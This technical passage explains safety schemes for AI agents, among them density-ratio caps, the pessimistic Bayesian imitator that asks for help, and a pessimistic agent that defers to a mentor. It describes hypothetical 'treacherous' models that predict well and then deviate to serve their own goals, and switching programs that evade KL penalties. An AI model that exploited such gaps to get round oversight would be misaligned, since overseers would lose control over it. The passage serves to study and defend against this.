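| 100 bits | 69.3 nats | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 15% | about 1 in 10²⁸ |

Capping the density ratio gives much more protection than penalizing KL, especially against switches that take many bits to describe. The KL penalty grows in proportion to Δ, while the density ratio doubles with every extra bit. In the silent-teacher experiment, if Mixtral alone produced a mostly silent episode once in 22,000 attempts, a cap of 100 would limit such episodes to 0.45%. Nobody appears to have run the experiment with such a cap.

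The cap has to apply to the whole episode, because caps on single actions multiply. Twenty actions with a cap of 2 each allow a 20-bit switch, and the agent could then continue with almost no further divergence from the reference.

A chi-squared penalty also discourages the switch, but a fixed β protects less as episodes get longer. With β = 0.05, a 20-bit switch that earns a total reward of 1 has a probability of only about 0.002%, as with the one-in-a-million behavior earlier. If the switch earns 1 at each of 1,000 steps, the probability rises to 1.9%. The designer would have to raise β in proportion to the total reward to keep the original protection.

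### A limit relative to the imitator

Unlike KL limits, ratio caps do combine in a simple way. For any sequence of actions,

policy/demonstrators = (policy/imitator) × (imitator/demonstrators)

where each term stands for the probability that it gives the sequence. If the policy never exceeds 100 times the imitator's probability, and the imitator never exceeds 10 times the demonstrators', then the policy never exceeds 1,000 times the demonstrators'.

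Bayesian imitation, however, limits the opposite ratio, of demonstrators to imitator. If one of the candidate programs describes the demonstrators correctly and starts with weight w, the imitator always gives a sequence at least w times the demonstrators' probability, so it can't badly underestimate what they do. But it can still give a small probability to something the demonstrators would never do, and then the ratio of imitator to demonstrators is infinite.

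The cost bound for quantilizers is likewise relative to the imitator. If the demonstrators would never cause a certain disaster and the imitator gives it a chance of one in 2²⁰ per episode, an agent with a cap of 100 could still cause it about 95 times in a million episodes. Even a cap of 1, which makes the agent a copy of the imitator, would result in about one per million.

Whether a risk of disaster is acceptable depends on the disaster. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject several arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten human extinction, including the Simplicity of Optimality Argument. This is consistent with the theorem about KL, because a plain imitator produces a bad plan only with the probability it assigns to that plan, whereas reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores highest and makes it more common.

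Keeping the agent close to the demonstrators themselves requires a reference that never gives an action much more probability than the demonstrators do. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose keeping the divergence and replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it.

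## Pessimistic Bayesian imitation that asks for help

The pessimistic imitator first addressed a problem in imitation learning, with no reward involved. As Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) explain in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, an imitator's actions affect the situations it faces next. One mistake can lead to a situation the demonstrator never encountered, where the imitator has nothing to copy and is more likely to make another. If it errs in a fraction ε of the demonstrator's own situations, the expected number of errors over T steps can grow as T²ε.

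Earlier theory assumed that the learner could start over. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda give the example of a sales representative who emails potential clients, and who can't restart a relationship with a real client or simulate one accurately enough to practice on. Their imitator therefore has one unbroken lifetime and no separate training phase. At each step, either the imitator or the demonstrator chooses an action, which may depend on everything that has happened so far.

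### How the imitator chooses

The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, which may be infinite but must be countable. Each has a positive prior weight. At each step, the imitator does the following:

1. Update the models' weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. Rank the models by weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model above it.
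3. Give each action the lowest probability that any kept model gives it.
4. Choose an action with those probabilities, and use whatever probability is left over to let the demonstrator choose.

The setting α lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller α keeps more models. The rule always keeps the top model and never keeps more than 1/α models.

Suppose three models have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and disagree about actions A, B and C.

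| | A | B | C | Asks for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (weight 0.6) | 70% | 30% | 0% | |
| Model 2 (weight 0.3) | 50% | 40% | 10% | |
| Model 3 (weight 0.1) | 0% | 0% | 100% | |
| Bayesian average | 57% | 30% | 13% | never |
| Pessimistic imitator, α = 0.2 | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| Pessimistic imitator, α = 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With α = 0.2, the second model stays because its weight meets its threshold of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The third model drops out because its weight of 0.1 is below its threshold of 0.2. For each action, the imitator uses the lower of the two remaining models' probabilities. These add up to 80%, so it asks for help the other 20% of the time. It never takes action C on its own, although the Bayesian average gives C a probability of 13%. With α = 0.05, the third model stays too. No action has a positive probability under all three models, so the imitator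 always asks for help.

If the demonstrator answers with A, the third model's weight falls to zero because it gave A zero probability, and the other two models' weights become about 0.74 and 0.26. The imitator then asks only 20% of the time when it faces the same choice again.

The same thing happens with the switching programs that undermine a KL penalty. When the triggering event occurs, such a program and an always-careful model predict different actions. If the imitator has kept both, every action gets a probability of zero and the imitator asks for help. One careful answer from the demonstrator then eliminates the switching program. The imitator's own actions never change the models' weights, so its mistakes can't count as evidence that the demonstrator would make them.

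### Keeping the true model in the set

All of the paper's safety guarantees depend on the kept models including the true model of the demonstrator. If model 3 were the true one in the example, the imitator with α = 0.2 would choose A or B 80% of the time, even though the demonstrator would never choose either.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if α is below δ times the true model's prior weight, the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. For a prior weight of one in 1,000 and an α of one in 100,000, the chance that the true model ever leaves the set is at most 1%.

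The proof uses the reciprocal of the true model's weight. This number doesn't rise on average when the demonstrator acts, because the true model gives the correct probabilities for the demonstrator's actions. A positive quantity that doesn't rise on average has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. The true model can drop out only if its weight falls from w to α or below, which multiplies the reciprocal by at least w/α, so the chance of this is at most α/w.

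### How often it asks

Let θ_t be the probability that the imitator asks for help at step t. The main theorem about queries limits the expected sum of the cubes of these probabilities over an infinite lifetime:

E[θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …] ≤ S, where S = |A| · (24/w + 12)/α³

Here |A| is the number of possible actions. The terms are cubed because the imitator sees the demonstrator's choice only when it asks, which happens with probability θ_t, and this multiplies each square by another θ_t. If it saw every choice, the same S would limit the sum of the squares, because a model that often disagrees with the demonstrator soon loses its weight.

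If the cubes of the query probabilities have a finite sum, the query probability tends to zero, but the queries may never stop, as four possible schedules show.

| Chance of asking at step t | Sum of cubes | Expected queries in the first million steps | Expected queries forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t² | 1.02 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1/t | 1.20 | 14 | no limit |
| 1/√t | 2.61 | about 2,000 | no limit |
| 1/∛t | infinite | about 15,000 | no limit |

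The theorem rules out only the last schedule. The expected number of queries in the first t steps is at most S^(1/3) · t^(2/3). The expected fraction of steps that need help therefore falls toward zero, but slowly, since halving the bound takes eight times as many steps. The theorem also doesn't determine when the queries will come. The imitator could work alone for years, then meet something new and ask 100 times in a row, which would add only 100 to the sum.

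S is usually enormous. Even with only two equally likely models, two actions and a 1% chance of losing the true model, α is 0.005 and S is about 960 million. The bound on the number of queries is smaller than the number of steps only once t exceeds S, so in this example it doesn't rule out a query at every one of the first 960 million steps. With α set to δ · w, S grows roughly as 1/w⁴, so each extra bit in the description of the true model multiplies S by about 16. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call this a weakness and don't know whether a better rate is possible.

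Their toy experiment did far better than the theorem guarantees. The demonstrator works for a travel agency and chooses restaurants for three clients by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and question, the answer is yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹² = 531,441 possible models. A client quits if the choices so far are over 100 times more likely under some other set of probabilities than under the right one. A single no to a question where the client always wants yes is enough to make them quit.

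With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps over 20 runs, and no client quit. Clients made a request on about three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of requests. If all the models had the same prior weight, S would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

The imitator was also cautious when it acted without asking for help. After 1,000 steps in one run, the best-supported model gave a 22% probability to one set of answers for the second client. The other models it kept gave probabilities from 11% to 44%, so the imitator used the lowest value, 11%.

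### How much likelier a bad event becomes

As long as the true model is in the set, the imitator never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. But the demonstrator may choose the same action when asked, so the total probability can be higher. If model 2 is the true one in the earlier example, the demonstrator chooses A 50% of the time. With α = 0.2, the imitator chooses A by itself 50% of the time and asks for help 20% of the time. The demonstrator chooses A in half of those cases, which brings the total to 60%. In general, if the imitator asks for help with probability θ, the total probability of an action is at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's.

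These factors multiply over a lifetime. The query theorem limits them on average, but a bad event might happen mainly in unusual histories where the imitator asks much more than expected. The final theorem has to allow for this. Let p be the probability that the demonstrator, acting alone, would cause some bad event within t steps. Let q be the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true model stays in the set. The proof shows that

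q · exp(−(t² · S/q)^(1/3)) ≤ p

and the theorem solves this for an upper limit on q. As p goes to zero, so does the limit on q, but only about as fast as 1/(ln(1/p))³.

This guarantee is very weak for ordinary numbers. With two models and two actions, it ensures that q stays below 1% over 1,000 steps only if p is below about 10^(−199,000). A cruder argument gives a better bound here. No action's probability can more than double at any step, so 1,000 steps raise the event's probability by a factor of at most 2^1000, and a p of 10^(−304) is small enough. In this example, the theorem gives the better bound only after hundreds of billions of steps.

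The result is much more useful when p is exactly zero. If the demonstrator would never cause a disaster, the imitator can cause one only if the true model drops out of the set, which happens with probability at most δ over the whole lifetime. But δ has to be very small if the disaster is serious, and lowering δ from 1% to one in a million multiplies S by 10¹².

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda chose to limit probabilities because earlier guarantees assumed a maximum possible loss. They argue that people keep the worst events extremely rare for good reason, so raising an event's probability from one in a billion to 1% is much more alarming than raising it from 1% to 2%.

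*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021) presented this work on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. There, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked whether the imitator could keep the probability of a catastrophe within a factor of 1 + ε of the demonstrator's. Cohen thought so but hadn't proved it. He was 75% confident that the looseness of the existing bound came from the proof rather than the algorithm.

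### The true model has to be on the list

The theorems assume that one of the candidate models matches the demonstrator exactly. If none does, the remaining models can all assign the same wrong probabilities, and the imitator then doesn't ask for help. Suppose a client of the travel agency wants a Michelin star 90% of the time, which isn't one of the three allowed probabilities. The client's first no rules out the model that gives yes a probability of 1, and further answers soon favor 2/3 over 1/3. The imitator then stops asking and leaves out the star a third of the time instead of a tenth. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda think it plausible that a bad event would remain unlikely if it is unlikely under the best available approximation, but they don't prove this.

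A longer list is more likely to include the true model. The list could contain every program that runs in linear time, weighted by length as in Solomonoff induction. But the true model would then have a tiny prior, and the designers would have to set α below that prior without knowing its value. Christiano guessed that the correct model of a human would have a prior below 2^(−10¹⁴).

One way to raise the true model's prior is to let the demonstrator act alone for a while and use the resulting weights as the starting point. If the true model reached a weight of 10%, an α of 0.001 would give a 1% chance of ever losing it. This works well if most wrong models make early mistakes, but it does little against models that predict correctly for a long time and go wrong only once.

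### Models that are wrong only once

Christiano described a case in which these models force the imitator to make many queries. Suppose there are a million equally likely models, of which one is correct, and a million decisions. On one unknown decision, every wrong model predicts the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single wrong model differs from the rest. The imitator can't ignore a single model that differs, because on the catastrophic decision that model is the correct one. It has to keep asking, and most answers eliminate only one model. The number of queries therefore grows in proportion to 1/w, whereas the total error of an ordinary Bayesian predictor grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. Cohen agreed that no algorithm could do better in this case and that his own bound was worse.

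He doubted that real models would behave like this. Most wrong models make mistakes all the time, so early queries should eliminate a large share of them. Later queries would depend on the weight of the remaining *treacherous* models relative to the correct one. A treacherous model predicts well until a wrong prediction would serve some goal of its own. He also expected many treacherous models to pick the same valuable moments, in which case one query could catch them all. Christiano replied that a competent treacherous model would avoid a moment that many others had picked, because the imitator would almost certainly ask for help then.

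Their main disagreement was about which kind of model is simpler. Cohen argued that a treacherous model has to work out what the demonstrator would do and also decide when to deviate, so an honest model that did only the first part should be shorter. Christiano answered that a part of a program isn't always shorter than the whole. A short program can search for a good model of the demonstrator and then run it, while writing out the model directly may take many more bits. If models are a trillion bits long, he wouldn't be surprised if the intended one needed 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one. The number of queries would then be proportional to 2¹⁰⁰, which would make the method unusable.

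Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched an algorithm for the simpler case of two actions and models that make definite predictions. It assumes that harmful models have a total prior weight of at most ε and that the true model has a prior weight of at least δ. The algorithm acts if all the remaining models agree, or if the models predicting one action outweigh those predicting the other by more than ε. Otherwise it asks for help. It makes on the order of log(1/ε) + ε/δ queries. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* leaves open whether ε/δ is manageable, and Christiano thought there was a significant chance that it is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He expected a similar method to work for demonstrators who act partly at random, with the number of queries growing as the square of ε/δ. Cohen warned that such extensions can fail because probabilities that shrink toward zero can still have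 an infinite sum.

### Waiting for the demonstrator

The theory assumes that the world doesn't change while the agent waits for the demonstrator to answer. An email can often wait, but a car approaching a junction can't, and doing nothing also has consequences. Kosoy's sketch assumes that asking is always safe, though she said that people should question this. Christiano worried that many systems could face the same new situation and all stop at once. In response, Kosoy proposed starting with a single AI project that would research how to organize such a world, instead of deploying trillions of robots that all need supervision.

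The bad-event theorem also requires the setting to be *fair*, which means that the world and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it. Clients may violate this condition by treating an automated recommendation differently from a personal one. The demonstrator may also choose worse after not following the recent history than they would have if they had been acting all along, and the theorem compares the imitator with a demonstrator who has been acting all along.

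Some practical systems group their requests for help into fewer interruptions. As Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe it, a 2021 method by Hoque and colleagues starts asking when the predicted error rises above one threshold and continues until it falls below a lower one. This takes more queries in total but is often easier for the person answering.

### Replacing exact inference with an ensemble

Restricting the list to linear-time programs makes the imitator computable in principle, but nobody can calculate the weights of so many programs. In their work on KL penalties, Cohen and colleagues call the imitator intractable and say they lack the tools to test it on language models. They suggest that a small *ensemble* of trained models could stand in for the kept set. But they are reluctant to recommend this where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers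 every important way to explain the data.

Researchers in robotics and driving already use ensembles in a similar way. Menda and colleagues (2019) had several imitators predict the action and gave the demonstrator control when the predictions disagreed enough, or when the chosen action differed too much from the demonstrator's. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda report that this made the imitator more robust, though only in environments that restart.

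Brantley and colleagues introduced another approach in 2020, which turns the disagreement into a cost. The learner practices in its environment without needing to ask anyone for help, and the cost encourages it to return to situations like those in the demonstrations, as *DITTO* (2023) describes. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) trains five networks, each on a different random sample of the same demonstrations. The learner gets a reward of +1 when the networks agree and −1 when they disagree.

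Five such networks may share a mistake, since they have the same design and nearly the same data. Training also searches for one good fit at a time, so it may never produce a model that fits every demonstration and then behaves differently. Typical measures of disagreement, such as variance, may barely react to a single model that disagrees in a large ensemble. The pessimistic imitator, by contrast, asks for help if one kept model rules out the action that all the others predict.

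*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proves a guarantee for ensembles that doesn't need a correct model of any demonstrator. In its strictest form, the method gives each output the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, and abstains with the remaining probability. The chance of an unsafe output is no higher than under the safest model in the ensemble, whatever counts as unsafe and whichever model is safest. The pessimistic imitator uses the same minimum, but here the protection comes from having one safe model in the ensemble.

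The method can also try several times before it abstains. If the lowest probabilities add up to 20%, it abstains 80% of the time with one attempt and 11% with ten, but ten attempts also raise the upper limit on the risk tenfold. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. Cui, Fu and colleagues find in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* that the method's frequent abstentions make it less useful.

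Applying the rule one token at a time makes this worse. An imitator that asks for help on 5% of tokens finishes a 100-token reply without help only 0.6% of the time. Taking the minimum over whole replies can't lower the chance of finishing without help and may raise it, but the imitator then has to compare complete replies instead of asking for help at the point where its models' predictions start to differ.

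## Reinforcement learning regularized toward a pessimistic imitator

Even a cautious imitator only tries to do what its demonstrators would do. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that also seeks the highest reward it can get while keeping its total KL divergence from the pessimistic imitator, rather than the Bayesian one, within a budget.

Two slogans from the paper summarize the change. A KL constraint toward a Bayesian imitator means "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do". In an unfamiliar situation, an open-minded Bayesian imitator can almost never rule out an action, so this rule forbids very little. With the pessimistic imitator, the rule becomes "Don't do anything I might never do", which forbids an action if even one plausible model gives it zero probability. The abstract shortens the two rules to "wouldn't" and "mightn't".

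### Why the budget also applies to the demonstrators

Let μ be the demonstrators' true policy, ν the pessimistic imitator and π the agent's policy. The proof takes four steps:

1. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model gives it. If the true model is among them, ν is at most μ for every action.
2. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so ν is also at most μ for every sequence.
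3. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger result, so π/ν is at least π/μ.
4. Taking logarithms and averaging over what the agent does gives KL(π‖ν) ≥ KL(π‖μ).

A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the demonstrators, even though nobody knows their exact policy. The lack of a triangle inequality no longer matters, because the imitator errs only by underestimating the probabilities of the demonstrators' actions.

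In the earlier example with three models and α = 0.2, suppose the first model is true. Always choosing A uses 0.69 nats of the KL budget, although that policy is only 0.36 nats from the demonstrators. Choosing C, which the demonstrators never do, would use an infinite amount. With the Bayesian average as the imitator instead, C has a probability of 13%, so the agent could choose it every time and use only about 2 nats.

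The switching programs lose their power for the same reason, because a program in the kept set can only lower the imitator's probabilities.

The guarantee holds only while the true model stays in the kept set, and whether it stays depends on which actions count as evidence. Suppose the demonstrators choose between A and B by flipping a coin, while a switching model predicts that they will choose A every time from now on. An agent with a budget of 10 nats can choose A 14 times in a row. If the imitator treated these choices as demonstrations, the true model's weight would fall by a factor of about 16,000 relative to the switching model's, and the true model might drop out. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator avoids this by updating only on the demonstrators' actions. The later paper makes the weights depend on the whole history, so anyone who builds the agent would need to keep the original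 rule.

### Combining the imitator with a cap

The first three steps of the proof don't involve logarithms, so they also apply to other measures. The largest value of π/ν is at least the largest value of π/μ, so a cap on the density ratio relative to the imitator also holds relative to the demonstrators. Averaging the ratios over what the agent does gives the same result for the coverage coefficient.

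Chi-squared divergence needs more care, because the imitator's probabilities can sum to less than 1. Suppose the demonstrators choose A or B with equal probability, and the imitator gives A 50% and B zero. For a policy that always chooses A, the density ratio relative to the demonstrators is 2 for A and 0 for B. Both ratios differ from 1 by 1, so the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average squared deviation, is 0.5. Relative to the imitator, only A counts, with a weight of 50%, so the same formula gives 0.25 and the guarantee fails. The coverage coefficient is 2 in both cases, so a designer should limit or penalize it directly.

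A cap and a pessimistic reference solve different problems. The table shows the highest frequency each combination allows for an action with a one-in-a-million probability under the Bayesian imitator, assuming the true model is in the kept set.

| Reference and limit | If the demonstrators never take the action | If they take it one time in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian imitator, KL limit of 10 nats | 76% | 76% |
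| Bayesian imitator, ratio cap of 100 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Pessimistic imitator, KL limit of 10 nats | 0 | 76% |
| Pessimistic imitator, ratio cap of 100 | 0 | 0.01% |

Cohen and colleagues propose the third combination. It prevents the agent from doing things the demonstrators would never do, but the agent can still routinely make a mistake that they make rarely. With the fourth combination, the quantilizer's bound on harm holds relative to the demonstrators, so the agent's own choices cause at most 100 times the expected harm that the demonstrators would cause.

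### When no policy fits the budget

When the kept models disagree, the imitator's action probabilities sum to some Z below 1. The probabilities of a policy that always acts must sum to 1, so it can't match the imitator exactly. Dividing the imitator's probabilities by Z gives the closest such policy, with a KL divergence of −ln Z.

If Z is 80%, this minimum is 0.22 nats. If the imitator would ask for help on 5% of tokens, a 100-token reply without help uses at least 5.1 nats of the budget before the agent does anything to increase its reward. If each action has zero probability under at least one kept model, Z is zero and no finite budget is large enough.

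Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to choose an action, which makes its policy a semi-distribution too. Their KL divergence formula sums only over completed sequences of actions, so declining to act uses none of the KL budget. The agent can always stay within the budget by copying the imitator and stopping whenever the imitator would ask for help. Ideally, a human demonstrator chooses the action whenever the agent doesn't.

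The demonstrator may pick an action that the agent could also have picked, so the action's total probability at that step includes both possibilities. If the ratio cap is M and the agent asks the demonstrator with probability q, this total is at most (M + q) times the demonstrator's probability of picking the action.

The agent doesn't have to ask as often as the imitator would. If the imitator would ask 20% of the time, the agent can act every time, which uses 0.22 nats of its budget per choice, so a budget of 10 nats covers about 44 such choices. The agent has to stop only when no action has a positive probability under every kept model, or when it has too little budget left to continue.

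This makes the need for supervision harder to predict. Cohen and colleagues find it encouraging that the cubes of the imitator's query probabilities have a finite sum, but that theorem applies to an imitator that asks with all of its leftover probability. An agent that asks less often gets fewer answers from the demonstrator, so the models may disagree for longer.

### What an interrupted episode is worth

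The designers also have to choose the reward for an episode in which the agent stops. Cohen and colleagues measure utility from 0 to 1 and suggest giving these episodes 0, which encourages the agent to act whenever its KL constraint allows.

Assigning a higher value to stopping would make the agent stop more often. If the best plan within the constraint has an expected utility of 0.3, the agent will follow it when stopping is worth 0 but stop when stopping is worth 0.5. The value therefore acts as a threshold, although the agent may then ask for help because a task is hard, even if all its models agree about what the demonstrator would do.

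Assigning stopping a value of 0 also gives the agent a reason to avoid situations where it would have to stop. This tends to keep it where the plausible models agree, but the agent may reject a good plan that needs one piece of advice. It plans as if stopping ended the episode, even if in practice a person would choose the next action and the work would continue.

### Attempts to approximate it

Because the pessimistic imitator is intractable, Cohen and colleagues couldn't test their solution. They said no state-of-the-art language model had been trained this way, and hoped their paper would motivate a major industry effort to produce one.

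They are reluctant to rely on ensembles because of the first step of the proof. If an ensemble leaves out the model that would have given some action zero probability, the minimum probability over the remaining models may be too high. Reinforcement learning will then exploit that action if it earns a high reward.

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a reinforcement learning agent with a pessimistic imitator as its reference. But researchers have built some of the parts for other purposes.

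*Credal prediction* replaces a single prediction with a set of plausible ones. In *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025) count a model as plausible if its likelihood is at least a chosen fraction of the best model's. This resembles the rule for the kept set but ignores prior weights. They approximate the set of plausible predictions with an ensemble, which *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) implements with 20 networks. Each network stops training at a different level of relative likelihood. The levels are evenly spaced, so if the lowest is 5%, the others are 10%, 15% and so on up to 100%.

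These networks differ partly in how well they fit the training data. But a switching model fits the demonstrations perfectly and differs only in a new situation. Stopping early gives no particular reason to expect that training will find such a model.

Training many networks also takes a lot of compute. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) addresses large models for which retraining an ensemble is often impractical. Its method aims to find the lowest and highest probability that any plausible model would assign to each possible answer. A pessimistic imitator needs the lowest probability for each answer, but the method is designed for prediction, where no optimizer is searching for its errors.

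Kalai and colleagues come closest to testing the sampling rule itself. They combined two ordinary sources of images with a third that hid a credit card number in each picture. Their method, consensus sampling, accepted images using the average of the two lowest probabilities, without any information about which source was which. Choosing a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one attempt, 10% with three and none with four.

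This was a small, easy test. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of hidden numbers could still be as high as 12%, and the two ordinary sources were the same image model, so they agreed completely. The third source gave its own image a probability of 1 and every other image zero, so the pessimistic imitator's stricter rule, which takes the lowest of the three probabilities, would have led to abstention almost every time. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a single hostile model can force this. In the imitation setting, an answer from the demonstrator could eliminate such a model, but their method has no demonstrator.

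They also warn that the overlap between independently trained language models may shrink exponentially with output length. They expect more overlap for yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified answers, such as chemical formulas. A pessimistic reference might therefore be practical for approving or rejecting an agent's actions well before it could write long replies.

Other work applies pessimism outside the imitator. *From Curiosity to Caution* uses it to lower the rewards of unfamiliar responses in best-of-N sampling, while leaving the reference policy unchanged. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, search for cautious but plausible hypotheses as a possible basis for safety guardrails. Their results are theoretical, and the paper ends with open problems that are obstacles to practical use.

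### The cost of running many models

Even if designers could find the right models, they would still have to run the whole kept set, which can contain up to 1/α models. An α of one in 100,000 could mean evaluating 100,000 models for every action. In the discussion under michaelcohen's 2021 forum post, Christiano argued that efficient learning algorithms probably run just one hypothesis most of the time. Running all the plausible ones could multiply the computation by the ratio of harmful to correct models, which also determines the number of queries.

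Kosoy replied that an efficient algorithm could probably consider several hypotheses without running all of them, because a treacherous model is itself an efficient algorithm that keeps track of both the demonstrator's behavior and its own plan. Christiano doubted that anyone knew how to write such an algorithm. Kosoy offered several ideas but said she was nowhere near a solution.

One of her ideas was that, for each prediction, the system would train a second model that makes the opposite prediction, then compare how quickly the two models train and how large their weights are. If the second model fits the demonstrations about as easily as the first, the system should ask for help. This would avoid storing a large ensemble, since it would search only for models that disagree about the current action. But it would require extra training for each decision, and ease of training might be a poor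 measure of plausibility.

### How far the agent can surpass its demonstrators

Cohen and colleagues accept that staying close to human behavior could limit what a superhuman system can do. They say their paper offers a way to build an agent that avoids catastrophe and is "decently-superhuman", but not a way to achieve "A+ performance".

With a KL budget of 10 nats, for example, an agent can always do something that its reference does once in 22,000 attempts. If the kept models agree about skilled human work, the agent could produce exceptional human work every time. But it could never take a step if even one plausible model assigns zero probability to the demonstrators taking it. Asking a demonstrator for help doesn't remove this limit, because they can only suggest what they would do themselves.

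This is a serious objection if the system is meant to do what people can't. People can recognize a cure for malaria or a won game of chess without being able to predict the steps that led to it, so a reward may still be accurate where imitation offers no guidance.

One answer is that learned rewards also fail in unfamiliar situations, and if designers can generalize from earlier judgments about reward to a new case, they can perhaps generalize from earlier behavior too. This answer is less convincing for chess, where anyone can check the result, than for a plan whose side effects nobody has thought to measure. The pessimistic reference is most useful for such a plan, because it can block a harmful step even if the reward omits the harm. But it also blocks harmless steps that no demonstrator would have taken.

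## A pessimistic agent that defers to a mentor

A pessimistic imitator blocks any action that has zero probability under some plausible model of its demonstrators. The agent in Cohen and Hutter's earlier paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), is instead pessimistic about the world. It doesn't have to stay close to any policy, so it may act quite unlike a person if every plausible model of the world predicts a good result. When the agent defers, a *mentor* (a human or a known-safe policy) chooses the action.

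### How the agent chooses

The agent starts with a countable list of world models. Each model gives probabilities for the next observation and reward after any history, and each has a positive prior weight that the agent updates by Bayes' rule. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. Go down the list from the most probable model, and keep models until their combined weight exceeds β.
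2. Value each possible policy by the lowest expected future reward that any kept model predicts for it, counting later rewards for less.
3. Find the policy with the highest worst-case value.
4. Draw one world model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their current weights, and calculate what that mentor would earn in that world. Defer if this exceeds the worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if the worst-case value is zero. Otherwise, follow the policy from step 3.

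Here β is a fraction between 0 and 1, not the penalty coefficient of the earlier sections. With a higher β, the agent keeps more models and is more pessimistic.

### Two models and one untried action

Suppose a system has two world models and processes orders by a usual procedure, which earns 0.6 per step under both models. The system has never tried a certain shortcut. Model 1, with a weight of 90%, predicts that the shortcut earns 0.9 per step. Model 2, with a weight of 10%, predicts that using the shortcut once ruins the business, and that the system earns nothing from then on.

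| | Value of the usual procedure | Value of the shortcut | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian average | 0.6 | 0.81 | Shortcut |
| Pessimistic agent, β = 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Shortcut |
| Pessimistic agent, β = 0.95 | 0.6 | 0 | Usual procedure |

With β = 0.8, the agent keeps only the first model and takes the risky shortcut, but with β = 0.95 it keeps both models and avoids the shortcut. Following the usual procedure will never change its decision, because both models predict the same results for that procedure.

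The mentor can break the deadlock. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the mentor always uses the shortcut and an 80% chance that it never does. The agent draws the shortcut-using mentor together with model 1 on 18% of steps, and the calculated value is 0.3 above the agent's own worst case. If the random margin is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers in 15% of these cases, or about once every 37 steps. If the mentor then uses the shortcut and earns 0.9, the agent can rule out model 2, and it uses the shortcut every time from then on. If the mentor follows the usual procedure, the agent learns that this mentor never uses the shortcut and stops asking.

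### What the agent earns

Cohen and Hutter's performance result assumes that the true world is on the list of world models, that the mentor's real policy is on the list of mentor models, and that real rewards always exceed some fixed positive number. Under these assumptions, the value of the agent's policy approaches or exceeds the mentor's with probability 1, and the probability of deferring tends to zero.

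The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the mentor's policy stays clearly better than the agent's forever. The agent would then keep deferring, sometimes for many steps in a row, and the models it retains would come to predict the results of the mentor's behavior over longer and longer stretches. If the mentor earned more over those stretches, the agent would copy that behavior. Any remaining advantage would have to lie further and further in the future, where discounting makes it negligible.

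The theorem doesn't bound how long this takes or how many queries the agent makes, whereas the pessimistic imitator has at least a loose query bound. Cohen and Hutter explain that general environments contain traps, which make a bound on total losses impossible.

The comparison also starts from the agent's current situation. If the agent has already ruined the business, the mentor couldn't earn much from there either, so the agent would still match the mentor. Protection against ruin therefore has to come from the safety theorem.

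### Unprecedented events

The safety theorem covers any event that a program can recognize, within chosen limits on time and memory, from the history and the action just taken. The agent's list has to include every world model that is computable within related limits. The chance that the agent ever causes such an event E for the first time by its own choice is then at most

(1 − β)/w_E

where w_E is the prior weight of a gloomy model. This model matches the true world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

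The proof uses the same kind of switching program that undermines a KL penalty, but here the switch protects people:

1. Until E happens, the gloomy model and the true model make identical predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed.
2. The true model's weight probably never falls far, for the same reason as in the pessimistic imitator.
3. If β is close enough to 1, the gloomy model therefore stays among the kept models.
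4. Any action that would cause E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers.

The designers need only an upper limit on how hard the event is to compute, so nobody has to define it or recognize it in advance. Cohen announced the work in an AI Alignment Forum post of the same name, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), which gives "Everyone is probably about to be dead" as an example of such an event.

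β may need to be very close to 1. Suppose the mentor acts alone until the true model has a weight of 10%, and describing the event takes 20 extra bits. The gloomy model then has about a millionth of the true model's weight, which is a weight of about one in 10 million. To keep the risk below 1%, β must be at least 0.999999999. Longer mentoring can't raise the gloomy model's weight relative to the true model's, because both fit the evidence equally well.

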